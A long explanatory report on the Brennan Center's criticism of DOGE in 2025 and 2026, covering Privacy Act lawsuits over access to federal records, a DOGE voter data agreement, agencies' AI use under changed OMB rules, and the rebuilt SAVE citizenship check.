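# The Brennan Center for Justice on DOGE, AI and federal government data in 2025

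## DOGE's access to federal records and the Privacy Act

The Brennan Center for Justice is a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. It is named after the Supreme Court justice William J. Brennan Jr. and turned thirty in 2025. The Center calls itself nonpartisan in *Joint Comment Regarding OMB's Request for Information*, which it filed with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other groups. It belongs to no party, but in 2025 its lawyers sued over one of President Trump's executive orders, and its president, Michael Waldman, attacked the administration's election policy in a weekly newsletter.

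President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025, renaming the US Digital Service, a White House technology office. Despite its name, DOGE was not legally a department, which only Congress can create. The order gave it the job of "modernizing Federal technology and software to maximize governmental efficiency and productivity", and DOGE teams began working inside the agencies. Officials soon described a second aim, finding fraud and waste, and the businessman Elon Musk became the public face of both.

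News organizations reported in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. In the Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026), the government told a court in April 2026 that the agency no longer had a DOGE team and that DOGE's "temporary organization" was about to expire. The Labor Department said that no DOGE affiliates remained there as of fall 2025. But the Department of Health and Human Services described its own DOGE effort as ongoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*.

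### Why agencies keep records apart

The Internal Revenue Service holds records of people's incomes, the Social Security Administration holds their medical and benefit histories, and the Office of Personnel Management holds the files of federal employees. In the 1960s the Johnson administration proposed merging such files into a national databank, saying it wanted only to remove duplicates and run statistics. Public anger ended the plan, as the journalist Julia Angwin recounts in an essay that DT Next published as *Secret Threats*. Three congressional committees held hearings on government computers between 1966 and 1971, and Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974.

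The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives the usual reasons for keeping agencies' records separate: it protects privacy, stops one part of government from using another's files to punish or harass people, and maintains public trust in the institutions that collect the records. The American Civil Liberties Union (2025) adds security as a reason, because a thief who breaks into a single combined database gets everything.

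Keeping federal data separate also has drawbacks. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed part of the intelligence failure on agencies that did not communicate, and former officials quoted in the Star Tribune's *DOGE aims to pool federal data, putting personal information at risk* said some combinations of data were clearly useful. The Privacy Act allows such sharing under certain conditions.

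### How the Privacy Act works

The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* (2025) explains that the Privacy Act's rules apply to a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another unique identifier. The Act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents.

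Before an agency keeps such a system, it must describe the records and their uses in a system of records notice, published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a function the law requires it to perform.

Then comes the ban. No agency may disclose a record from the system without the written consent of the person it concerns, unless one of thirteen exceptions applies. Two of them carried most of the argument about DOGE:

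- The need-to-know exception covers officers and employees of the agency that maintains the record, if they need it to perform their duties. A DOGE staffer therefore has to pass two tests: being a genuine employee of that agency, and needing that record.
- The routine use exception covers disclosure for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record. The agency must have described that use in its system of records notice beforehand, so the wording of an obscure notice can decide whether a transfer is lawful.

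The Privacy Act's remedies are much weaker than its ban on disclosure. A person harmed by an unlawful disclosure can sue for "actual damages" of at least $1,000, but must show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that actual damages means proven financial loss, which people seldom suffer just because a stranger opened their file. The act also doesn't empower courts to order an agency to stop disclosing records. It allows injunctions only for narrower purposes, such as making an agency show people their own files or correct them.

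Most of the plaintiffs against DOGE wanted a court order stopping its access to records, so they relied on the Administrative Procedure Act instead of suing directly under the Privacy Act. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court block or set aside agency action that is "not in accordance with law", which includes action that breaches the Privacy Act. The action must be "final", and the plaintiff must have no other adequate remedy. Government lawyers argued that the plaintiffs already had an adequate remedy because the Privacy Act offers damages, so they could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act.

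### What DOGE reached

Within weeks of the January order, news outlets reported that DOGE affiliates had gained or sought access to payment records at the Treasury, tax information at the Internal Revenue Service, employment records at the Office of Personnel Management and benefit records at Social Security. In late March, DOGE also gained access to the payroll system that covers 276,000 federal workers, Rogelberg (2025) reported for Fortune. At the Department of Labor, DOGE affiliates received access to a financial system containing employees' Social Security numbers. At the Department of Health and Human Services, they received names, Social Security numbers and clinical information on Medicare patients. Judge John Bates found that this information fell outside the purpose Trump's orders had set for DOGE.

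The best audited case of DOGE's access to federal records is at the Treasury bureau that makes the government's payments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the bureau had mistakenly given a DOGE employee temporary power to create, modify and delete data in one of three systems. The auditors found no sign that the employee changed anything, but they found that the bureau had put in place only five of the fourteen security controls they checked.

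The Social Security Administration holds the widest range of data. *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) lists Social Security numbers, citizenship status, birth dates, bank accounts, tax information and medical history, which the agency holds for nearly everyone in the country. DOGE asked for access to records that still included people's names. Career officials resisted and then resigned, and a new acting head of the agency gave DOGE access.

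On 20 March 2025 Trump signed the information silos order. FlowingData's *Ignoring citizens' privacy to build a centralized database and track people* quotes its central demand for "both the intra- and inter-agency sharing and consolidation of unclassified agency records". Trump also told agency heads to rescind internal guidance that impeded this sharing and to review their system of records notices. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and this one applied only as far as the law allowed, so the Privacy Act's disclosure ban and its exceptions remained in force. But the order shifted the burden of justification from officials who requested another agency's records to officials who refused to share them. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) connected the order with reports that DOGE might be building one central database, which DOGE could also have searched with AI tools.

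### The Center's objection

Five days later Trump signed the March 2025 elections order. Its best-known clause would have required people to show a passport or similar document when registering with the federal form. Another clause directed DOGE and the Department of Homeland Security to review state voter lists. The Brennan Center's *Justice Department Has Demanded Voter Files from at Least 27 States* (2025) notes that these lists can hold driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers.

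The Brennan Center's *The President's Executive Order on Elections, Explained*, published in response on 1 April 2025, argued that the files were sensitive and "should not be available to nongovernmental actors and businesses". It added that DOGE had given no guarantee against misuse, and that DOGE's claims of fraud in federal programs had already shown "an alarming level of error". The Center warned that DOGE employees might use the files to announce fraud that had not happened, or might take faulty analyses to state officials and press for aggressive purges that would remove eligible voters. As a precedent, it cited activist groups' use of bad data in 2024 to challenge the eligibility of tens of thousands of registered voters. The Center also said that giving DOGE the files would break state and federal privacy law.

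Most of these claims were predictions. The explainer gives no example of DOGE misusing a file and no figure for DOGE's error rate. The phrase about nongovernmental actors was also open to dispute, because the government's position was that DOGE's people were government employees. The point about error is stronger, because matching two large lists by name and birth date will produce false matches, and an analyst looking for fraud has little reason to remove them.

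The Center also sued, representing the League of Women Voters. In April 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked what Waldman called the key part of the order, ruling that the Constitution gives Congress and the states the power to regulate federal elections. Other parts remained in litigation. Other plaintiffs (unions, a retirees' association, a group of states and EPIC) brought the lawsuits over agency databases and made the Privacy Act arguments in them.

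### The government's answer and the courts

In those database suits, the government argued that DOGE team members were employees of the agencies they worked in, carrying out the president's priorities, and that a judge who locked them out was preventing an elected president from supervising his own administration. It said the team members needed broad access because they had a broad mandate to modernize systems and find fraud. It also denied that anyone had been hurt, arguing that if thousands of ordinary Social Security staff may read a person's file, one more employee reading it does not injure that person.

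Judges disagreed about standing, the rule that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury before a federal court will hear the case. In April 2025 Judge G. Steven Agee of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland and Virginia, wrote that "abstract access to personal information" was not enough (Fortune, 2025). The case was a suit by the American Federation of Teachers over Treasury, Education Department and personnel records. In August a panel of the same court threw out the plaintiffs' injunction because it thought they would struggle to defeat the need-to-know exception, given how open-ended DOGE's duties were.

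The panel also calculated that a plaintiff who must win on five independent issues, with a 75 percent chance on each, has about a 24 percent chance of winning the case (0.75 to the fifth power). On that reasoning, the plaintiff should not get an injunction, because even with a good argument on each issue they are more likely than not to lose.

Results in other cases were mixed. Judges refused to intervene in three of the ten suits the Congressional Research Service lists because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair. A New York judge granted an injunction over personnel records in June 2025. The parties to that case, with EFF on the plaintiffs' side, were still arguing over a final judgment in April 2026 (EFF 2026).

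The Social Security case went furthest in the courts. Judge Ellen Lipton Hollander in Maryland issued a temporary restraining order on 20 March 2025 and a preliminary injunction on 17 April. The Fourth Circuit declined to suspend the injunction, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 6 June. The Court's brief unsigned order, quoted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Wins at Supreme Court; Conservative Majority Ends Limits on Data Access*, let the agency give DOGE team members the records "in order for those members to do their work". The justices stated the usual test for a stay and did not discuss the Privacy Act. In a dissent quoted by the law professor Steve Vladeck, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that the public interest favored "unfettered access" before anyone had established DOGE's right to it.

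On 10 April 2026 all fifteen active judges of the Fourth Circuit decided the appeal, in a ruling that partly favored each side. Nine held that the plaintiffs had standing. Judge Toby Heytens compared the injury to "intrusion upon seclusion", an old common-law wrong in which the prying itself is the harm, as when someone reads another person's mail or goes through their wallet. He answered the government's question about one more employee with a hypothetical in which a psychiatrist hands a patient's private journal to the office janitor, who reads it. The patient has plainly suffered an injury, even though both men work in the same office. Heytens and colleagues also disavowed the multiplication of probabilities.

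Nine judges also voted to vacate the injunction, but only three judges belonged to both majorities. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026), the court vacated it because the plaintiffs had not shown likely irreparable harm on the evidence Hollander had when she ruled. That evidence dated from the spring of 2025, when the plaintiffs objected to the access itself and did not allege misuse.

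None of these rulings finally settles whether the access broke the Privacy Act. Hollander has since allowed the plaintiffs to seek internal records and communications. On 26 June, Hollander (2026), in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*, rejected a government motion arguing that nothing was left to litigate because the DOGE team was gone. Congress could settle the main questions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it could specify whether DOGE-type staff have a "need to know", or let courts issue injunctions against disclosure. Representative Lori Trahan (2026), in *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, has proposed a wider reform of the act.

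### The copied file and the voter data agreement

The first of two later disclosures that bear on the Center's warning came in August 2025 from Charles Borges, then Social Security's chief data officer. In Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), his lawyers alleged "serious data security lapses" by DOGE officials that put the data of more than 300 million Americans at risk. The complaint centered on a live copy of the Numident, the agency's central file of Social Security number holders, which Borges said DOGE staff had placed in a cloud environment without independent security oversight. The agency replied that the data was in a secure environment walled off from the internet and that it knew of no compromise. Borges did not allege that the data had been stolen. His complaint supports the Center's general point that nobody could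 guarantee the safety of data in DOGE's hands, but it has no bearing on voter lists.

The second disclosure came from the government. On 16 January 2026, Justice Department lawyers filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record" in the Social Security case, withdrawing or qualifying statements that officials had made under oath in March 2025. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, forwarded it to the appeals court. The lawyers wrote that Social Security had discovered a request that a political advocacy group made that same March, asking two members of the agency's DOGE team to analyze state voter rolls the group had acquired. The group's stated aim was to find evidence of voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states. One of the two signed a "Voter Data Agreement" as an agency employee and sent it to the group on 24 March. The agreement never went through the agency's review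 process for data exchanges, and the agency learned of it only in November. In December, the agency referred the matter to the office that enforces the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees.

The signed agreement went out one day before Trump issued the elections order and eight days before the Center published its explainer. When Center staff wrote that DOGE employees "could try" to use voter files to claim fraud, they could not have known that a member of a DOGE team had already signed an agreement to work with people who had that purpose.

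Other admissions in the notice bear on the missing guarantee against misuse:

- A DOGE team member searched the Numident on the morning of 24 March, four days after the restraining order.
- On 3 March a team member had emailed Homeland Security an encrypted file, copying in a senior DOGE adviser. Social Security believes it held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but has been unable to open it.
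- From 7 to 17 March, team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company's server that the agency had not approved for this. The agency cannot tell what they put there or whether it is still there.

The most important question is whether any Social Security data reached the advocacy group, and the evidence partly supports the government. The agency's commissioner, Bisignano (2026), told the Senate Finance Committee in February that staff had searched electronic records, reviewed a year of emails and made forensic copies of the hardware, and had found no evidence of sharing. He also revealed that the signer had been the agency's acting chief information officer, who left in June 2025. I don't think the search was conclusive, because the agency had said a month earlier that it could not reconstruct what went to Cloudflare.

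Emails released in 2026 show DOGE staff and the political group discussing how to transfer data once the agreement was in place, according to Democracy Docket's *New records show paper trail of DOGE voter data pact*. The outlet's founder chairs the board of Democracy Forward, which obtained the emails and represents the plaintiffs. The government blacked out the political group's name. True the Vote, an activist group that had publicly urged DOGE to check voter rolls against federal records, denied that it was the group, according to Democracy Docket's *DOGE worked with political group to probe voter rolls, Trump admin admits*.

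In a July 2026 article that Common Dreams republished, Brennan Center staff wrote that it was "still unclear" whether DOGE members had shared any personal Social Security data. They treated the agreement as a sign that federal officials might work with activists who challenge voters in bulk.

The last step in the Center's warning, the purge of eligible citizens, is the least supported. Neither the government's notice nor the reported emails describe a voter who lost a registration through DOGE's work. According to EPIC, former Justice Department lawyers said the department did intend for DOGE to compare state voter data with Homeland Security and Social Security records. But the Center's own research suggests that inaccurate lists often don't lead to purges. It counted at least 185,232 challenges to voters' eligibility in 2024 and found that the vast majority of mass challenges do not lead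 to wrongful removals, because election workers check them. In Gwinnett County, Georgia, five to ten experienced staff spent six days a week in 2022 reviewing 37,000 challenges from one organization, and removed no ineligible voters as a result.

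## Artificial intelligence in federal decisions

DOGE's teams ran some of the records they obtained through AI tools, and the White House pressed the rest of the government to adopt AI. Lawfare described an "AI-first strategy" among some of the administration's leaders, with fewer requirements for AI developers and faster use of AI inside agencies. Officials linked the strategy to spending cuts from the start. *100 Days of DOGE* (Larkin, 2025) reports that Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla employee whom the administration put in charge of technology at the General Services Administration (GSA), told staff that AI would be a key part of reducing costs. The GSA handles purchasing and shared technology for other agencies, so its choices affect the whole government.

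### What DOGE and the agencies used AI for

In early February 2025, the Washington Post reported that DOGE members were feeding sensitive data from across the Department of Education into AI software on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They wanted to review all the department's spending and expected the review to justify deep cuts to its budget and staff. A department spokeswoman, Madi Biedermann, responded that nothing "inappropriate or nefarious" was going on. In May, Larkin wrote that it was still unclear how DOGE was using federal data with AI models, so it is hard to say which cuts, if any, came from the software.

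Frazier (2025), in *Using AI to Improve the Government*, argued that entering personal records into a company's AI system probably counts as a disclosure under the Privacy Act. He thought the answer would be less clear if the model ran on the government's own computers. His argument assumed that the DOGE members were not Education Department employees, which the government disputed in the database lawsuits.

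On 22 February the Office of Personnel Management emailed all federal employees, telling them to list five things they had accomplished that week or risk losing their jobs. NBC reported, based on three anonymous sources with knowledge of the system, that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would assess the replies to determine whether each person's work was "mission critical". Musk denied this, writing that language models were "not needed here" and that the email only checked whether employees "had a pulse". It is unclear from NBC's story whether a manager would have reviewed the model's assessments.

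The GSA confirmed that it had its own chatbot, GSAi, which it gave to 1,500 employees. They typed in requests and decided what to do with the answers. A spokesperson said the agency had spent eighteen months building it in-house, so the work began under President Biden. Shedd said that having a smaller workforce run the same programs was a "huge opportunity" for automation, and he suggested that AI coding tools could replace employees across the government. His remarks are good evidence of what he intended, but they don't show that GSAi replaced anyone.

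The evidence on how regulations were chosen for repeal comes from government records in Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. In late May and early June 2025, Scott Langmack at the Department of Housing and Urban Development forwarded spreadsheets that presented "the system's thorough analysis" of the regulations each program group worked with. The analysis marked sections for complete or partial elimination. Democracy Forward infers that "the system" was AI, partly from earlier reports of a "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool" and partly from the terms of its own records request. That is plausible, but the emails don't confirm it or show how free program staff were to reject an entry. The broader policy is certain, because a GSA guide from February 2025 told agencies to use AI in reviewing their policies, and the Department of Veterans Affairs released records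 confirming that it used AI to repeal guidance documents.

Bloomberg Law's *Viral DOGE Deposition Videos Can Remain Online, Judge Rules* (2026) reported that DOGE staffers Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh testified in a court case about using ChatGPT to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. For each grant, they asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and it had to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in under 120 characters. The question did not define DEI, and "at all" invited a yes for even a faint connection. ChatGPT flagged a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's heating and air-conditioning system, according to Rogelberg's *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC* (2026).

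Judge Colleen McMahon later held the cancellations unconstitutional and ordered the government to rescind the termination letters, though not to pay the grants immediately. According to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, she also pointed out how little the two men understood about the grants or about government. People were involved in these decisions throughout, but their involvement is a weak safeguard if they know too little to notice a bad answer.

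### The Center's position

On 2 April 2025 the Brennan Center held a public discussion called "The Risks of Government by AI". In its announcement, the Center wrote that the administration was cutting the workforce and planning to replace those workers with chatbots and automated tools, while "working to tear down safeguards" from the Biden years. It added that many of the technology executives who stood to profit had paid for Trump's campaign, and that the early moves looked like an effort to create "a corporate-driven state". On the registration page, the Center used milder language, asking whether the fears were well-founded, what the risks to privacy and democratic governance were, and how the public could trust the process given the role of technology billionaires.

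These are the Center's words as an institution, not necessarily the views of the panelists. The panel included Faiza Patel, who directs the Center's liberty and national security program, Wired reporter Vittoria Elliott, and Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. The Center released the recording as a podcast, *The Risks of Government by AI* (2025).

The claim about replacing workers accurately described what Shedd and others said they wanted. There is much less evidence that AI did replace workers. The federal workforce shrank by roughly 250,000, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60 percent of federal AI uses with a known status were still in a pilot or an earlier stage. AI probably did little of the departed workers' work in 2025.

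Musk is the obvious example of a vendor with political ties, since he led DOGE while owning the AI company xAI. According to Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), xAI signed an eighteen-month contract in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for 42 cents per agency. OpenAI charged $1. Neither company can be making much from these fees, but both may gain later if agencies come to depend on their products. Political favor doesn't explain the whole list of vendors, which included Anthropic, a company the Pentagon later designated a "supply chain risk" in a public dispute.

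Hickok's article gives more support to the Center's concern about accountability. The government said the models in USAi, the GSA's platform for general-purpose AI, had no guardrails "beyond those provided by our model providers". That leaves those providers to decide what the models may do.

### What changed in the rules

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and days later he told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to revise its rules for agencies. The new memo is dated 3 April 2025, one day after the Center's event. The Center had not yet seen it when it wrote that the administration was tearing down safeguards.

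OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out Biden's rules. Under Trump, OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Both focus on AI that affects people's rights or safety.

| Safeguard | Biden memo, 2024 | Trump memo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI the rules cover | AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision affecting rights or safety | The same basic test, now under the single label "high-impact AI" |
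| Testing, impact assessment and independent review inside the agency | Yes | Yes, and an official must sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Checking for unequal results across demographic groups | Yes, and the agency must stop using the AI for decisions if it cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | No separate check, but the assessment must cover effects on civil rights |
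| Telling people when AI led to a decision against them | Yes | No |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Yes, where practicable | Only in pilots, "when possible" |
| Human review and appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, "when appropriate" |
| Consulting affected communities | Yes | An option for users and the public to send feedback |
| Exemption for small, short pilots | No general exemption | Yes, if the agency's chief AI officer certifies the pilot |

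"Tear down" accurately describes what happened to the rules on discrimination, notice and opting out, but overstates what happened to the rest. The loss of notice also weakens the appeals safeguard, which survived, because people who don't know AI contributed to a decision are unlikely to appeal on that ground. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, stated its objection in the title of *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*.

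Trump's and Biden's memos use the same words to set the standard for waiving AI safeguards. Each lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) nevertheless calls Trump's standard broader. In its response to Biden's rules, the Brennan Center (2024) welcomed "needed safeguards" but warned that agencies had "expansive discretion" to waive them or opt out.

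Agencies also used their discretion over which tools to count as affecting rights or safety. Homeland Security first put 33 percent of its 2024 AI uses in that category, then reduced the share to 20 percent after downgrading several immigration tools, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. New America quotes the Center's criticism that Biden's guidance focused on effects on individuals and played down the wider system in which agencies use these tools.

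The new timetable may have mattered as much as any deleted rule. Biden's safeguards had been binding since 1 December 2024. The new memo canceled them and gave agencies 365 days to document that they were following the replacements, so for most of the time DOGE was active, no agency faced a deadline to stop using a tool that lacked them. Hickok writes that the government also removed its public lists of AI uses from AI.gov soon after Trump took office. The new memo kept the requirement to publish these lists every year, but the government missed its own deadline in November 2025.

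The memo covers DOGE's projects unevenly. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for firing federal workers, so a model used to assess the five-bullet emails for that purpose would have needed testing and human oversight. Choosing regulations to repeal isn't on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, although repealing a rule can affect far more people than firing an employee.

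### Compliance since April 2026

The deadline for the new safeguards was 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found very different results. Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The Energy Department relabeled two tools as not high-impact, which exempted them. Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services were among the departments that neither answered nor posted an update. Homeland Security published its update in July, and a Center for Democracy & Technology lawyer told FedScoop that the changes were "puzzling and uneven".

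Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The missing information doesn't prove that an agency skipped a test, but outsiders cannot check safeguards that aren't documented. Later updates, such as the one from Veterans Affairs, have filled some of the gaps.

Brookings also matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of the uses that agencies had flagged under Biden's rules, 85 percent kept an equivalent label. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine Justice Department tools for law enforcement. In more than half of the 32 cases, they reasoned that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Under that wording, an agency can avoid the safeguards by pointing to a human who makes the final choice, even if that person follows the AI closely.

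In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO, the federal government's auditor, compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that an expert panel had identified and concluded that the guidance fully addressed only two.

### The case for federal AI

Agencies may still have good reasons to use AI. Frazier, who thought DOGE's work at the Education Department probably broke the law, also argued that AI "can and should transform the federal government". His examples from the Biden years include an Army Corps of Engineers system that predicts floods more accurately and a Social Security tool that finds people who qualify for benefits they aren't receiving. Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025), which is more hostile to DOGE, similarly argues that the technology served to consolidate power under Musk but that another administration could use it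 for the public's benefit.

Frazier (2025) wrote in *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI* that OMB's April memo kept some safeguards while making AI the default way to improve services. He thought the outcome would depend on how often agencies used waivers. So far they seem to use them rarely. Agencies have more often avoided the safeguards by relabeling a tool. FedScoop found that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

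DOGE may even have slowed the federal government's adoption of AI. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that the mass firings included many recently hired AI specialists, who were easy to dismiss because they were still on probation. DOGE also presented AI as a way to cut jobs, which gave the remaining staff a reason to resist it, and its handling of data made agencies warier of sharing theirs. The argument is reasonable but hard to test. Brookings acknowledges that nobody knows how many of the new specialists left, and agencies' reported AI uses have kept increasing in number.

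Federal agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and 2,133 in the next full count, for 2024. For 2025, 41 departments and agencies reported 3,611, up 69 percent in a year, according to the Revolving Door Project. Agencies labeled 445 of these high-impact, more than the 351 they had flagged as affecting rights or safety a year earlier, but a smaller share of the total (12.3 percent, compared with 16.5 percent). Contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed uses for which agencies gave development details.

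Brookings cautions that some of the growth reflects clearer reporting instructions, and that agencies differ in what they count as AI, with some including ordinary statistical software. The totals also exclude the Defense Department, some intelligence agencies and the AI that DOGE deployed.

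## How the SAVE citizenship check changed and where it errs

DOGE also helped rebuild SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a much older system that government offices use to check a person's citizenship or immigration status. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it. For most of its history, offices used SAVE to check immigrants who applied for benefits or licenses. Since May 2025, states have been able to run their whole voter lists through it. SAVE is separate from the SAVE Act, a bill that would require people to prove citizenship when they register to vote.

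The Brennan Center called SAVE's results "useful, but not definitive" in *Homeland Security’s “SAVE” Program Exacerbates Risks to Voters* (July 2025), mostly because of the records behind the tool. SAVE holds no full list of citizens. It sends a person's details to other agencies' databases and passes on what they return, as DHS explained in its public notice for the rebuilt tool, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025). If SAVE can't confirm that someone is a citizen, that person may be a noncitizen or a citizen whose record is missing or out of date.

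### The check before 2025

The federal immigration service created SAVE in 1984 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. Benefit offices queried it by touch-tone telephone, according to GAO. Congress ordered a nationwide version in 1986. A 1996 law required the immigration service to answer any government agency that asked about a person's status for a lawful purpose, and some election offices began using SAVE on that basis.

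An election official could check only one person at a time. The official typed in the voter's name, date of birth and a number from an immigration document, such as a naturalization certificate. According to GAO's *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits* (2017), the check then had up to three steps:

1. SAVE searched several databases automatically and answered within seconds.
2. If that search did not settle the person's status, the office had to request additional verification. A USCIS employee searched more records by hand, usually in three to five working days.
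3. If the status was still unclear, a further review took ten to twenty working days, and USCIS could ask the office for more documents.

The Center explains that the second step, additional verification, was required for voters whenever SAVE could not confirm their citizenship or identified them as noncitizens. If that step also failed, the office had to give the voter a chance to prove citizenship.

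This version could not confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States, because immigration files don't cover them. It was also impractical for checking a whole voter list. Most election offices don't have voters' immigration numbers, and at the 2017 price of 50 cents a query, checking five million voters would have cost about $2.5 million.

### What changed in May 2025

DHS and the Social Security Administration signed a data-sharing agreement on 15 May 2025, according to the National Immigration Law Center's explainer *Unprecedented Expansion of SAVE* (2025). EPIC reports that USCIS announced the rebuilt SAVE a week later.

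An election office can now search SAVE with a Social Security number, a name and a date of birth. USCIS sends these to the Social Security Administration, which compares them with its Numident file. It reports whether each item matches and adds a citizenship code, such as "A" for a US citizen or "B" for a noncitizen who may work. It also returns the person's place of birth and whether they have died. The Numident covers vast numbers of people born in the United States, so SAVE can now check them too.

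Offices can also upload a file listing hundreds of thousands of voters. SAVE opens a separate case for each person, and the office can collect the results after 24 hours. State and local offices no longer pay to use SAVE, in line with the March 2025 elections order.

The new search by Social Security number lacks a safeguard that SAVE previously had. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements “SAVE” Program* (2025) acknowledges that such a search "does not allow for a second and third step review". USCIS staff have no direct access to Social Security's system, so they cannot look further into its answer. When a bulk upload returns no answer for a voter, SAVE prompts the office to resubmit the case with more information rather than request additional verification.

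In July the Center pointed out that few states collect full Social Security numbers from voters, which limited the new search. By the end of October SAVE also accepted the last four digits, which removed that limit.

DHS had by then added US passport records from the State Department, which help SAVE confirm the citizenship of people born abroad to American parents. Previously, SAVE could do so only if they had obtained a certificate of citizenship or the State Department had sent USCIS a record of their passport decision. But the bulk upload did not at first accept passport numbers, so the addition was little help to a state checking its entire list.

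The next planned extension to SAVE was a search by driver's license number, which was not yet working when DHS described it in October 2025. SAVE would send the number to state licensing agencies, or to a national law enforcement network that holds license data, and get back the person's other government numbers, which it could then use to search federal records. This matters for elections because many voter files contain license numbers.

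USCIS counted more than 205 million SAVE queries of all kinds by October 2025, compared with 25 million in all of 2024. It later told PolitiFact that more than 59 million queries since the relaunch had been about voters. USCIS keeps records of completed checks for ten years, including those of US-born citizens. DHS conceded that it "cannot mitigate" the risk that these citizens have no say in how USCIS uses their information.

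### Where the records fall short

Social Security did not build the Numident to prove citizenship. Congress first required the agency to establish applicants' citizenship in 1972, but the agency did not begin asking all applicants and keeping their answers until 1978. The Center concludes that the file lacks full citizenship information for Americans born before 1978, all of whom were at least 47 when its brief appeared. Leland Dudek, a former Social Security official, also said the records were not designed to prove citizenship and might be outdated, according to the Latin Times (2025).

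It is unclear how many older, US-born voters this gap affects. Social Security's reply includes a place of birth, and birth in a US state almost always makes a person a citizen, even if the citizenship field is blank. The Center did not discuss the place-of-birth field, which DHS described in its notice three months later.

Naturalized citizens face a greater risk. Many received a Social Security number before they became citizens, and the Numident may keep listing them as noncitizens unless they report the change. Their place of birth can't correct the mistake, since it is outside the country. The Fair Elections Center, a voting rights group, said searches by Social Security number were "likely to ensnare" these voters.

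People born abroad to American parents can have a similar problem. Many are citizens but have never applied for a certificate, and the Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025) warns that Social Security's data may not include them.

The Center also objects to three older datasets. Two of them, the Automated Targeting System and TECS, belong to Customs and Border Protection and draw on the FBI's terrorism watchlist, which the Center says contains mistaken identities. The third is a database of foreign students that depends on what university staff enter. These objections are the weakest part of the Center's critique, because a mistaken watchlist entry has little bearing on whether someone is a citizen, and the Center gives no figure for wrong citizenship answers that came from these sources. DHS's October list of the systems SAVE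 queries includes the student program but not the Automated Targeting System or TECS, although their data could still reach SAVE through another system.

The Center's evidence on additional verification is stronger, because it comes from GAO's audit. GAO counted 86.6 million SAVE checks between fiscal years 2012 and 2016. About 14 million of them prompted agencies to request additional verification, and nearly 60 percent of the time the agencies did not. Some had good reasons, such as an applicant withdrawing or offering a different document for a new search. But 14 percent of the agencies that received prompts ignored every one. Two county offices responsible for elections were among the agencies that ignored all or nearly all of their prompts in 2016.

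GAO blamed unclear instructions, which said in one place that agencies "must" request the extra search and in another that it "may" be necessary. USCIS also had no way to ensure that users completed their training. These figures cover all types of SAVE users, so they don't show the failure rate for election offices. USCIS has since tried to teach agencies about the requirement, but the Center found little public information on whether that worked.

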